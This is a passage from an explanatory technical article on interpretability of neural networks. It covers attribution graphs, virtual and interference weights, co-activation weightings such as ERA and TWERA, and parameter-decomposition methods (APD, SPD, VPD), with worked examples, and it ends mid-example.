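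The same paper shows how the shape of the tree can depend on a researcher's settings. It considers $k$ related concepts that are active together, each of which differs from the shared direction by a vector of length $\alpha$. Representing only the shared direction becomes cheaper than keeping the concepts separate when the penalty per active latent exceeds

$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}$$

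Merging saves the penalty on $k - 1$ latents and adds $k\alpha^2$ to the error. For two concepts with $\alpha = 0.3$, merging lowers the total loss when the penalty is above 0.18. For the same network, a dictionary trained with a penalty of 0.1 would keep the concepts separate, and one trained with a penalty of 0.2 would merge them.

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) likewise notes that nested training doesn't guarantee the same useful latents across training runs or levels of sparsity. Even if the runs agreed, the hierarchy might not come from the network, since the same categories in the text could produce the same tree each time. Training hierarchical dictionaries on a network with shuffled weights, as Bricken and colleagues did for ordinary ones, would help to identify how much of the hierarchy comes from the text. The weights of later layers would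 provide more direct evidence. The network uses the general category "dog" if many later neurons take input along its direction and respond alike to every breed. If each neuron instead responds to a different mixture of breeds, the category mainly helps people interpret the dictionary.

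## Reading the weights between features

To find out whether a network uses "dog" as a category, we need to know which later latents take input from the "dog" latent. A *local* account of such a connection explains what it did on one prompt, while a *global* account covers every prompt. In the earlier example of Polish surnames, a global account would list everything that can activate the later unit, and how strongly. Local accounts are easier to read because few latents are active on a prompt, but we need a new one for each prompt.

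### Tracing one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues build local accounts in the form of attribution graphs. One of their examples is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which an 18-layer language model completes with "DAG". They replace the model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder and add back the transcoder's error on this prompt, so that the outputs match exactly. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token takes from earlier tokens, and the factors that rescale the residual stream. The direct effects of latents on one another are then linear, and the edge from a source latent $s$ to a target latent $t$ has the strength

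$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up every path between the two that doesn't pass through another latent. The edges into a latent add up to its input before the threshold for firing. Tokens and transcoder errors also have edges to latents, and latents have edges to the possible next tokens. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes the computation step by step. One backward pass from a node gives the strength of every edge into it, so a graph needs about one pass per node.

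Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so researchers prune the graph. They first take the absolute values of the edges entering each node and scale them into shares that add up to 1. To find a node's influence on the output, they multiply the shares along each path from the node to the output, then add up the results for all paths. For example, if a latent supplies 40 percent of the input to a second latent, which supplies 50 percent of the input to the output, the first latent has 20 percent influence through that path. The default settings keep the nodes responsible for about 80 percent of the total influence, then the edges responsible for about 98 percent of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically leaves one in 10 nodes and one in 500 edges.

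The threshold trades length against completeness, which measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from other nodes in the graph, instead of from errors or pruned nodes. For another acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

This graph is fairly small, but pruned graphs often have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so researchers also group nodes by hand. In the "DAG" example, three latents respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's initial D matters on this prompt, so the three can share one label. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the groups they needed.

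Many researchers now use attribution graphs. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public version of the method, and a report on Neuronpedia describes replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations. The way the graphs are pruned has changed little. For example, *What Happens Inside Agent Memory* (2026) keeps the 4,096 most influential latents, then the smallest graph that retains 80 percent of node influence and 95 percent of edge influence.

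Because the graphs hold attention patterns fixed, they can leave out essential steps in the model's computation. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traces its answer, "B", back to the letter B in the list of options but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. That step depends on which tokens the attention heads attend to.

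The graphs' predictions are reasonably accurate for what they cover. On 20 prompts, the graphs' estimates of one latent's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first latent from the model. But a mechanism found on one prompt may not carry over to the next, even when the behaviour is the same. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent active on all of them. Latents also tended to be less general in larger transcoders. Graphs of the same behaviour may therefore contain different sets of latents, which someone has to recognise as equivalent.

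### Virtual weights

A global account needs the part of each connection that stays the same on every prompt. For latents of two transcoders on the same token, this is the dot product of the earlier latent's decoder direction $d_s$ with the later latent's encoder direction $e_t$. More generally, if the vector $a_s d_s$ passes through a matrix $M$ on its way, it contributes

$$e_t^\top M\,(a_s d_s) = a_s\,\big(e_t^\top M d_s\big)$$

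to the input of $t$. The number in brackets is the *virtual weight* $V_{st}$. It depends only on the weights of the network and the transcoder, so we can compute it without running the network on any text.

On a direct path along the residual stream, $M$ is the identity matrix. On a path through an attention head, $M$ is the product of the matrices the head uses to read from the stream and write back to it. The contribution then also depends on the head's attention weight on the source token, which varies with the prompt. For a cross-layer transcoder, $d_s$ is the sum of the directions the latent writes at all layers before $t$.

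The source can also be a token, whose starting vector then replaces $d_s$. Dunefsky and colleagues computed these weights for a latent in the first layer of GPT-2 small. The tokens with the largest weights were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the latent responds to the endings of European surnames, mostly Polish ones. In this case, the weights were enough to find a sensible label without any examples of text.

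Connections between latents are often harder to read. Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest virtual weights for a latent that makes the 18-layer model name a game. One connected it to a latent for ultimate frisbee, but many connected it to latents with no clear relation to games. For 1,000 latents, they then checked whether each connected pair was ever active together in about 150 million tokens. Even among the top one-millionth of positive weights, a substantial share joined latents that were never active together. Some of these connections may matter on rare text outside the sample, but the rest probably don't affect the model on ordinary text.

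### How a narrow stream forces connections

These connections can arise even if every latent matches a real feature of the network. Suppose that five latents write to a residual stream with only two dimensions, along directions 72 degrees apart. A later latent should respond to French text and nothing else, so it reads along the direction of the "French" latent. Each virtual weight is the cosine of the angle between the two directions:

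| Source latent | Angle | Intended weight | Virtual weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| French text | 0° | 1 | 1 |
| Chess | 72° | 0 | 0.31 |
| Cooking | 144° | 0 | −0.81 |
| Computer code | 216° | 0 | −0.81 |
| Law | 288° | 0 | 0.31 |

A different encoder direction would only move the problem to other weights. In two dimensions, the direction has two numbers, so fixing the weights from two sources determines the weights from the other three. For example, keeping the French weight at 1 and setting the chess weight to 0 doubles the law weight to 0.62.

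The unwanted connections do harm only on some texts. Suppose the later latent fires when its input exceeds 0.4. With the weights in the table, an English text about chess gives it an input of 0.31, which has no effect. An English text about a lawsuit over a chess tournament gives it 0.62, and it fires by mistake. A French recipe gives it 1 − 0.81, or 0.19, so it fails to fire. If such texts are rare, training exerts little pressure to remove the connections, and a reader who sees only the weights can't tell whether the connections matter.

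*Interference weights* are virtual weights that are irrelevant or harmful to the network's behaviour and exist because many connections share few dimensions. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, produced them in a network that compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and recovers them. Each feature needs only a connection to its own copy, so 9,900 of the network's 10,000 virtual weights serve no purpose. When they trained a second network from a different random start, the useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

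Useful weights and interference weights can overlap in size, so a reader can't separate them by ignoring the small ones. This overlap occurs in the weights of the base64 latent in the network that Bricken and colleagues studied. Olah and colleagues reproduced it in a second toy network, which compresses a more complicated set of connections. They call their findings very preliminary.

They also think it quite likely that safety researchers can ignore interference weights, at least mostly, but say that this claim needs serious scrutiny. Interference weights are real connections, and one hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs that make a network behave wrongly, often by design. In the example above, someone could trigger the "French" latent with English text by writing about law and chess. A description of the network that left out the interference weights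 would not predict this.

### Weighting connections by co-activation

One remedy is to measure how often two latents are active together. Ameisen and colleagues use two versions of this idea. For a source $i$ and a target $j$, the *expected residual attribution* (ERA), which Dunefsky and colleagues had also computed, is

$$V^{\text{ERA}}_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_j > 0)\, a_i\big]\, V_{ij}$$

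The indicator $\mathbf{1}(a_j > 0)$ is 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. ERA is therefore the average contribution over all tokens, counting only those on which the target is active. Weak activations often have unclear meanings, so the second version gives more weight to tokens on which the target is strongly active. This is the *target-weighted expected residual attribution* (TWERA):

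$$V^{\text{TWERA}}_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}$$

Suppose that a target latent is active on 10 of 1,000 tokens, five times at strength 4 and five times at strength 1. Four hypothetical sources then compare as follows:

| Source latent | Virtual weight | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never active with the target | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| At strength 2 on the target's five strong tokens | 0.4 | 0.004 | 0.64 |
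| At strength 2 on the target's five weak tokens | 0.4 | 0.004 | 0.16 |
| At strength 20 on every token | 0.05 | 0.01 | 1.0 |

Both measures remove the largest virtual weight, which has no effect on these tokens. Only TWERA distinguishes the second source from the third. Sorting by TWERA made the "game" latent's connections much easier to interpret, keeping the link to ultimate frisbee and filtering out many unrelated latents.

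The last row of the table shows a weakness of TWERA. A source with a very small virtual weight gets the highest score because it is always active, but it contributes the same amount on every token, so it can't make the target respond differently to games than to anything else. Ameisen and colleagues found many tiny virtual weights with large TWERA values, and concluded that the measure changes which connections seem important as well as removing interference.

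A more basic problem is that ERA and TWERA can miss inhibition. Claude 3.5 Haiku has latents that make it say it can't answer, and latents for well-known people and places suppress them. If the suppression always succeeds, the two kinds of latents are never active together, so both measures are zero. They would then miss a connection that helps explain why a model sometimes invents facts about people it doesn't know.

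Another remedy is to study a narrow subject, where few latents are relevant. For addition problems with numbers from 0 to 99, Ameisen and colleagues kept only latents active on at least 10 of the 10,000 problems. Most of the remaining connections made sense. For example, latents that make Claude 3.5 Haiku output a number ending in 5 get input from latents for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8". Unlike an attribution graph, such a description covers a whole class of prompts. But arithmetic is unusually easy to study, because researchers can test every problem and plot when each latent fires. In the 18-layer model, 2,931 latents were prominent on addition, which still leaves about 4.3 million possible pairs.

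*Circuit Insights* (2025) goes back to using the size of the weights, but treats a connection as meaningful only if its weight is far larger than the others. It labels a latent using the tokens found this way, then checks that the latent fires on them, which could catch a misleading connection from a token to a latent. A fuller study of a small network shows that size alone is less reliable for connections to the model's output.

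### All the weights of a small transformer

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-block transformer with about 2.9 million parameters, a 256-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder of 4,096 latents and computed every virtual weight between tokens, text positions, latents and outputs. Because the network has no normalisation, these weights describe its computation exactly when the transcoder's error is added back.

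There are 5,120 possible inputs, because a text can have up to 1,024 positions in addition to the 4,096 tokens. Multiplying the number of sources by the number of targets, and by four for connections that involve the four attention heads, gives the size of each group:

| Connection | Virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Input to output | 21.0 million |
| Input to latent | 21.0 million |
| Latent to output | 16.8 million |
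| Input to output, through attention | 83.9 million |
| Input to latent, through attention | 83.9 million |
| Input to input, setting how much attention one pays to the other | 104.9 million |
| Total | 331.4 million |

The expanded network therefore has more than a hundred times as many weights as the original. These weights connect units that are easier to understand than neurons, but there are too many to read unless most are interference and can be ignored.

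Turner and colleagues measure each weight in two ways. *Effectiveness* estimates how much the output probabilities would change without the weight. If $a$ lists the weight's contributions to the scores of all possible next tokens, and $p$ lists their probabilities, it is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}_p(a)\big]$$

The variance is zero if the weight raises every score equally, because that doesn't change the probabilities. The result is in nats, the same units as the network's loss. For a weight $w$ that affects only the score of token $j$, the formula becomes

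$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\, p_j(1-p_j)\big]$$

where $s$ is the activation of the source. Suppose that $s$ is 1 and a weight of 1 leads to a token with a probability of 20 percent. The estimate is then 0.08 nats. A weight of 3 that leads to a token with a probability of one in a million gets 0.0000045 nats, about 18,000 times less. Large weights can therefore have almost no effect if the rest of the network makes their target very unlikely.

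*Helpfulness* is the average increase in the loss when the weight is removed, so harmful weights have negative values. In the example, removing the weight of 1 would lower the token's probability from 20 percent to about 8 percent. This raises the loss by 0.86 when that token comes next and lowers it by 0.14 when another token does. The weight is helpful if the token comes next more than about 13.5 percent of the time in such contexts. Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so estimating the average takes a lot of text. For weights that lead directly to the output, a formula makes the estimate possible with little computation. The other weights require a lot of computation, so Turner and colleagues measured helpfulness only for samples of them.

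### From "IN" to "utions"

The main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, a neurotransmitter. The network has to predict the final "E" after the token "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to the output leads to the token "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so raising its probability can only make the predictions worse. But other parts of the network lower the score of "utions" so much that the weight has little effect. The weight is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN".

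Sorting the weights from "IN" by effectiveness gives a much more sensible list, in which all the top tokens are upper-case continuations, with "T" first and "E" second. This is strong evidence that real networks contain interference weights. The connection runs from one token to another, so a badly trained transcoder or a wrong label can't explain the result.

Raw size is sometimes a good guide. The largest weights of one latent for Chinese text lead to parts of Chinese characters and to the Chinese full stop, and these weights are very helpful. But the largest weights of a latent for the ends of French and other European words lead to Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moves the Arabic-script weights down the list but leaves some harmful weights near the top.

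Even useful weights can be hard to interpret separately. Another latent fires on line breaks in computer code, but its largest positive input weights are from positions in the text. Its weight from the line-break token is small, and its weights from other blank-space tokens are strongly negative. Turner and colleagues found that positions barely matter, because their direct input and their input through attention almost cancel out. The attention heads carry evidence that the text is code on both line breaks and other blank space, and the negative weights stop the latent from firing on the other blank space. Effectiveness and helpfulness identified these negative weights, but someone still had to work out how they combine with attention.

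Across the network, the most effective weights were almost all helpful. In a sample of 1,111 weights chosen to include many extreme values, the most effective helpful weight in each group was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful, so a threshold can't separate the two completely.

### How many weights remain

To find out how short the description could become, Turner and colleagues removed weights from least to most effective and measured the loss on new text:

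| Weights removed | Weights left | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.01 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.07 |

The original loss is 3.38, compared with 8.32 for guessing all tokens with equal probability. Removing 85 percent of the weights loses only 1.4 percent of that improvement. Removing the smallest weights instead was far worse at every level of pruning. These results look somewhat better than they should, because the expanded network also includes the transcoder's error as a correction on each token, which none of the weights explain.

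The remaining 50 million weights are still 17 times the number of parameters in the original network. Removing 99 percent of the weights leaves about as many as the original has, but makes the predictions much worse.

A better measure than effectiveness might allow a shorter list. Turner and colleagues estimated how short it could be from a random sample of 7,765 weights. About 47.6 percent were helpful on average, which would be 158 million in the whole network. Many of these have tiny effects, but even those with a statistically clear benefit would number in the tens of millions.

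The total helpfulness is much more concentrated. An estimated 2.43 percent of weights, about 8 million, account for 90 percent of it, and 13.6 percent, about 45 million, account for 99 percent. The 8 million figure is the most hopeful result in the study because it is less than three times the original number of parameters.

It is hard to estimate how much worse the network would perform without the missing 10 percent. Scaling up the sample's totals gives about 6.1 nats of benefit from all the helpful weights and 0.5 nats of harm from all the harmful ones. If these effects simply added up, keeping only the best 2.43 percent would lose 0.6 nats of benefit and avoid 0.5 nats of harm, leaving the network about 0.1 nats worse. But they don't simply add up, since the totals imply a net benefit of 5.7 nats and the network's real advantage over guessing is 4.9. A few very helpful weights could also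 distort an estimate from such a small sample. A proper test would require measuring the helpfulness of all 331 million weights, which Turner and colleagues found too computationally demanding even for this network.

The method takes too much compute to use on large models. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has far too many pairs of latents to test the removal of each connection. Turner and colleagues don't expect effectiveness to scale well either, except for connections that lead to the output, so researchers would still need substitutes that take less compute, such as TWERA.

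The exact percentages may not carry over to other networks. This one has a single block, so it has no chains of latents across layers. More layers would probably make the weights harder to read, since each layer adds connections through the same narrow stream. Some of the transcoder's latents respond to several unrelated things, and the network's attention heads probably do too. The loss was still falling when training stopped, and more training might have removed some harmful weights.

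### Why filtering may not be enough

Turner and colleagues conclude that no method of ranking these weights is likely to give a short, readable list, and that researchers need a different set of units. They argue that the number of connections a computation requires depends on the units chosen. Suppose a network's vocabulary has 500 upper-case tokens, and the network learns that upper-case tokens tend to follow each other. Expressing this rule as connections between tokens takes 250,000 weights, and a perfect filter would keep them all because every one is helpful. With one unit for "upper case", the same rule needs 500 connections into the unit and 500 out of it.

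This argument explains why filtering can fail, but it doesn't show that better units exist for the whole network. Some of what a language model learns is irregular, such as which endings complete which words, and no general category can replace those connections. Still, the original network does the same job with 2.9 million parameters, so a description much shorter than 50 million weights is possible, though it is hard to find one that people can also read.

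The measurements could at least help researchers recognise better units. Nearly all the weights between good units would be ineffective or harmful, and removing those would leave a short list of helpful ones. Some researchers train transcoders to have few connections from the start. Others look for units in the network's weights instead of its activations, although Turner and colleagues expect the virtual weights between such units to contain similar interference.

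## How a network's weights can be split into components

SAEs and transcoders learn their units from activations, and the connections between these units can far outnumber the network's own weights. *Parameter decomposition* instead splits the weights into components. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that has learned that the sky is blue, perhaps using neurons scattered over several layers. Some part of the network's weights must supply this fact when a text needs it, but on a text about tax law, the network should behave the same without that part.

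All of a network's weights can go into one long vector $\theta$. A *parameter component* is a vector of the same length, and a decomposition writes $\theta$ as a sum of such components:

$$\theta = P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_C$$

Each component has an entry for every weight in the network, though most entries may be zero. Adding up only some components gives another network with the same layers but different weights. Researchers can run this network on any text, so they can test whether a component matters by removing it and comparing the outputs.

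### Four requirements

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* asks four things of the components:

- They add up to the network's weights.
- The network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
- Removing the unneeded ones, in any combination, leaves the output unchanged.
- Each contains as little computational machinery as possible.

Several obvious decompositions meet only some of these requirements. Each neuron's weights could form one component. These components would add up to the network's weights, but many neurons are polysemantic, so the description would be longer than necessary. The whole network could be a single component, which would meet the first three requirements but explain nothing. A decomposition that ignored the first requirement could reproduce the network's outputs through different steps, as the cross-layer transcoder did in the hand-built example.

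Braun and colleagues call components with these properties the network's *mechanisms*, though their list of properties doesn't include removal in any combination. They think of a mechanism as a step in the network's algorithm and suggest defining a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. "Cat or car" would then be a feature only if the network had a mechanism for that combination. According to theoretical work they cite, a network can't have more mechanisms than weights. This limit is far too high to make a network readable, but there is no such limit on the size of a dictionary.

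### Singular value decomposition

Linear algebra already has a standard way to split a matrix into rank-one pieces, called *singular value decomposition*:

$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

The input directions $v_i$ are at right angles to each other, and so are the output directions $u_i$. The positive number $\sigma_i$ is the size of the $i$-th piece, and $r$ is the rank of the matrix. Each piece is simple, and the pieces add up exactly to $W$. Braun and colleagues note that earlier researchers found interpretable structure in networks this way.

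Singular value decomposition can't return more pieces than the rank of the matrix, however, and a network with superposition can have more mechanisms than that. Suppose a network compresses five features into two dimensions, along directions 72 degrees apart. Its matrix has two rows and five columns, with one column for each feature. The decomposition gives two pieces, each of which mixes at least four features. At most one feature can be represented with a single piece, and the other four need both, so a feature needs at least 1.8 pieces on average. The two singular values are also equal, so any two perpendicular output directions give a valid decomposition, and we can't learn anything about the features from which pair it returns.

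Five rank-one pieces, each holding one column of the matrix and zeros elsewhere, describe this network better. They add up to the same matrix, and an input with only one feature needs only one piece, because the other four multiply zeros. When the network expands the two numbers back to five, a learned offset and the ReLU remove most of the interference, so the same pieces still work for this step.

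Singular value decomposition can't find these five pieces because it depends only on the matrix, not on which inputs occur or which differences don't affect later layers. It also decomposes one matrix at a time, whereas a mechanism may span several.

### Components as large as the network

In January 2025, Braun and colleagues introduced *attribution-based parameter decomposition* (APD), which learns full-size components by gradient descent. For each input $x$, APD estimates from gradients how much each component affects the output. It then adds up the $k$ components with the largest estimates to form a reduced network, $\kappa(x)$. Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

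$$\Big\lVert \theta - \sum_c P_c \Big\rVert^2, \qquad D\big(f_\theta(x),\, f_{\kappa(x)}(x)\big), \qquad \sum_{c\ \text{active}}\ \sum_{l,m} \lvert\lambda_{c,l,m}\rvert^p$$

The first term keeps the sum of the components close to the original weights. The second term compares the outputs of the two networks using a measure of difference $D$. The third term is a penalty that favors components that have low rank and span few layers, where $\lambda_{c,l,m}$ is the $m$-th singular value of component $c$ in layer $l$, and $p$ is between 0 and 1.

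Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew. In the network with five features in two dimensions, the learned components pointed almost exactly along the right columns but were about 11 percent too short. The penalty on singular values probably contributed, since a shorter component has smaller singular values.

The second network was harder to decompose. It had to compute $x_i + \text{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each of 100 inputs, using only 50 neurons. It spread each function over several neurons, so no single neuron corresponded to one function. APD still found a component for each of the 100 functions. Removing half of the components usually changed the output only slightly, as long as the components for the active inputs remained. The error was sometimes much larger, because some components also held part of a second function. APD gave similar but less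 clean results when the 50 neurons were divided between two layers.

The method was impractical for larger networks. Every component takes as much memory as the original network, so if the number of components grows in proportion to the number of weights $N$, memory grows with $N^2$. For a small language model with 28 million weights to decompose, 10,000 components would require storing 280 billion numbers. The results also depended heavily on $k$, which researchers have to choose before they know how many mechanisms an input uses. The gradients could also be misleading, because they measure the effect of a tiny change in a component rather than the effect of removing it completely.

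### Rank-one subcomponents and causal importance

*Stochastic parameter decomposition* (SPD), which appeared in June 2025, addresses these problems. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, split each weight matrix into rank-one *subcomponents*:

$$W^l \approx \sum_{c} U_c^l \,(V_c^l)^\top$$

Subcomponent $c$ in matrix $l$ reads along $V_c^l$ and writes along $U_c^l$. A matrix can have more subcomponents than its rank, which allows for superposition. A rank-one piece of a 768-by-3,072 matrix takes 3,840 numbers, so 10,000 pieces take 38 million, whereas 10,000 full components take 280 billion. If a mechanism has a rank above one or spans several layers, researchers have to group its subcomponents afterwards.

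SPD replaces $k$ with a learned *causal importance*, $g_c^l(x)$, which runs from 0 to 1 and says how far the network needs a subcomponent on input $x$. A tiny neural network for each subcomponent predicts this value from the dot product of $V_c^l$ with the activations. Training then multiplies the subcomponent by a random mask

$$m = g + (1-g)\,r, \qquad r \text{ uniform between 0 and 1}$$

so that $m$ lies in $[g, 1]$. If $g$ is 1, the subcomponent stays whole. If $g$ is 0.95, the mask can remove up to 5 percent of it, and if $g$ is 0, the mask can remove any amount. The output should stay the same for every permitted combination of masks.

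One loss penalises the gap between the original matrices and the sum of the subcomponents. Two more penalise changes in the output, one with masks on all the matrices and the other with masks on one matrix at a time. The last penalises the sum of $\lvert g\rvert^p$, which pushes every causal importance $g$ down until removing more of a subcomponent would noticeably change the output. Shortening the subcomponents doesn't reduce this loss because it acts on $g$, so SPD avoids most of the shrinkage seen in APD.

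The table gives average cosine similarities between the true columns and their closest matches, and the ratios of their lengths. A perfect result would be 1 on both measures.

| Toy network | APD: direction, length | SPD: direction, length |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998, 0.893 | 1.000, 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996, 0.935 | 1.000, 1.010 |
| 5 in 2, with an added identity matrix | did not find the mechanisms | 1.000, 0.992 |
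| 40 in 10, with an added identity matrix | did not find the mechanisms | 1.000, 1.031 |

SPD also decomposed the network that computes 100 functions, but its result differed from APD's. Both methods split the matrix that leads into the neurons into one part for each function. APD also split the matrix that leads out of the neurons into about 100 parts. SPD found 50 subcomponents there, but nearly all of them seemed to be active together whatever the input, so they form a single component that copies the neurons' outputs back into the residual stream. Bushnaq and colleagues think SPD's result is correct and APD's is wrong because $k$ was chosen poorly.

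Their case is reasonable, since SPD reproduced the network's computation more cleanly. But they had been unsure what the correct answer was, so the experiment is weaker evidence than the tests with known columns. SPD's result also depended on the penalty on causal importance. When the penalty was too high, SPD, too, split the outgoing matrix into roughly one part per function. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* later traced most of this splitting to a technical flaw that allowed masks slightly below zero.

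SPD also worked on a version with three layers, whereas APD had struggled with more than two. However, the results for networks with several layers varied with the random starting weights. In the two-layer network, the subcomponents' effects were slightly too large, and the researchers did not understand why.

### Eight pieces of an identity map

The identity matrices in the table test whether parameter decomposition avoids feature splitting. An identity matrix returns its input unchanged, so one short label is enough to describe it. But a transcoder trained to imitate it could keep adding latents for ever narrower ranges of inputs.

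Suppose we split the identity map on a plane into eight rank-one pieces, $d_1 d_1^\top$ to $d_8 d_8^\top$, where the $d_k$ are unit vectors and neighbouring directions are 22.5 degrees apart. For an input along $d_1$, the first piece alone gives exactly the right output. For an input between two directions, the nearest piece loses at most 4 percent of the vector's squared length. One piece is therefore almost enough for any input, whereas a split into two perpendicular pieces needs both on nearly every input. If we judged the two splits only by how many pieces are active on each input, we would prefer the one with eight pieces.

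The eight pieces don't add up to the identity $I$, however. Any set of $n$ evenly spaced directions in a plane, with $n$ at least 2, gives

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} d_k d_k^\top = \frac{n}{2}\, I$$

so eight pieces add up to $4I$. We can repair the sum by adding a remainder of $-3I$ and declaring that no input ever needs it. The decomposition now meets the first requirement, but it fails the test of removal in any combination:

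| Parts switched on | Output for the input $d_1$ |
|---|---|
| Only the first piece | $d_1$ |
| All eight pieces | $4d_1$ |
| The first piece and the remainder | $-2d_1$ |
| All eight pieces and the remainder | $d_1$ |

A test that compared only the full sum with the single active piece would miss the problem. Switching on the other seven pieces without the remainder makes the output four times as large as it should be. Random masks also produce a large error. If the first piece stays on and each of the other parts gets a random mask, the average squared error is 1, the same as if the output were always zero. The worst-case error grows with the number of pieces, since 16 pieces would add up to $8I$.

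Shrinking each piece to a quarter of its size would also fix the sum, without a remainder. But the first piece would then supply only a quarter of the output for $d_1$, and producing the full output would take seven of the eight pieces, since only the piece at right angles to $d_1$ contributes nothing. The two perpendicular pieces would then be better.

SPD behaved as this argument predicts. In the smaller network, it had 20 subcomponents available for the identity matrix but used two and shrank the rest to almost nothing. In the larger network, it used ten for an identity matrix of rank ten. The two subcomponents in the smaller network have no meaning individually, because many other pairs would add up to the same matrix. They are active together on every input, so a reader can group them and label the whole matrix once.

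### Masks chosen to do damage

Random masks can miss faults that appear only with unusual combinations of mask values. Suppose the output changes only when ten particular subcomponents are more than half on and ten others are more than half off. If all twenty have a causal importance of zero, about one random mask in a million meets this condition. When researchers decomposed language models using only random masks in training, an optimiser could find permitted masks that made the models' predictions worse than random guessing.

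*Adversarial parameter decomposition* (VPD), the method that *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* introduced in May 2026, therefore trains against such masks. It keeps the rule that each mask must lie in $[g, 1]$. Within these limits, an optimiser adjusts the values of $r$ by gradient ascent to make the output as wrong as possible, while the subcomponents and causal importances learn to keep it right. VPD also adds an explicit remainder for each matrix,

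$$\Delta^l = W^l - \sum_c U_c^l\,(V_c^l)^\top$$

which always has a causal importance of zero. The optimiser can switch this remainder on or off, so VPD can't hide part of a computation there, as the eight-piece split did. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{VPD} = \beta_1 \mathcal{L}_{adv} + \beta_2 \mathcal{L}_{stoch} + \beta_3 \mathcal{L}_{imp} + \beta_4 \mathcal{L}_{freq} + \beta_5 \mathcal{L}_{\Delta}$$

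where the constants $\beta_1$ to $\beta_5$ set the weight of each term:

| Term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| $\mathcal{L}_{adv}$ | Changes in the output under masks chosen to do damage |
| $\mathcal{L}_{stoch}$ | Changes in the output under random masks |
| $\mathcal{L}_{imp}$ | The total causal importance of all subcomponents on each token |
| $\mathcal{L}_{freq}$ | Subcomponents that are important on many tokens |
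| $\mathcal{L}_{\Delta}$ | The size of the remainders |

The random masks keep training from stalling early on and from concentrating only on the worst cases. The penalties on causal importance use $\lvert g\rvert^p$, and $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. Starting with a high $p$ makes early training easier, and lowering it brings the penalty closer to a count of the important subcomponents.

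VPD also predicts causal importance differently. In SPD, each small predictor receives only how strongly the input activates its own subcomponent, although later layers may determine whether the network needs that subcomponent. VPD uses a single transformer that receives activations from the whole network. For a language model of 67 million parameters, this transformer has about 400 million weights in its eight layers alone. It isn't part of the explanation, and the masks are meant to stop it from doing the network's computation. But the transformer's size makes it hard to find out why a subcomponent matters on one text and not on another.

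### Unrelated mechanisms in one piece

Restricting subcomponents to rank one does not guarantee that each is simple. If two mechanisms write along the same direction $u$ but read along different directions $a$ and $b$, their sum is still a rank-one matrix:

$$u a^\top + u b^\top = u\,(a+b)^\top$$

The same happens if the two mechanisms share an input direction. If no token requires both, only one subcomponent is important at a time, whether the mechanisms share a subcomponent or have one each, so separating them does not lower $\mathcal{L}_{imp}$.

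*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes a theoretical network in which this happens on a larger scale. The network fits 64 rank-one circuits into layers 21 neurons wide and uses one circuit at a time. In each layer, groups of eight circuits share the same source or target neurons, so eight merged pieces can replace all 64 without increasing the number active at once. In some trained decompositions, the researchers also saw signs that single subcomponents took part in two unrelated computations, one when the input pointed along the reading direction and the other when it pointed the opposite way.

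The frequency penalty is meant to separate such mechanisms. For each subcomponent, it multiplies the total importance on a batch of text by a logarithm of the same total:

$$\mathcal{L}_{freq} \propto \sum_c n_c \log_2(1+n_c), \qquad n_c = \sum_{\text{tokens}} \lvert g_c\rvert^p$$

Suppose one mechanism is fully important on ten tokens and the other on ten different tokens. The penalty is 20 × log₂ 21, or about 88, for a merged subcomponent and 2 × 10 × log₂ 11, or about 69, for two separate ones. The researchers justify the logarithm by description length, since a subcomponent that matters more often needs more precisely specified weights to keep the total error low. They also say they chose the formula largely by experiment and aren't confident it is the best one.

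The same penalty can split a mechanism that really is general. Suppose a rank-one matrix $u d^\top$ responds to dogs. Every dog is either a corgi, with the activation vector $d + c_1$, or a poodle, with the vector $d + c_2$, and all three directions have length one and are at right angles. Two narrower pieces add up to the same matrix:

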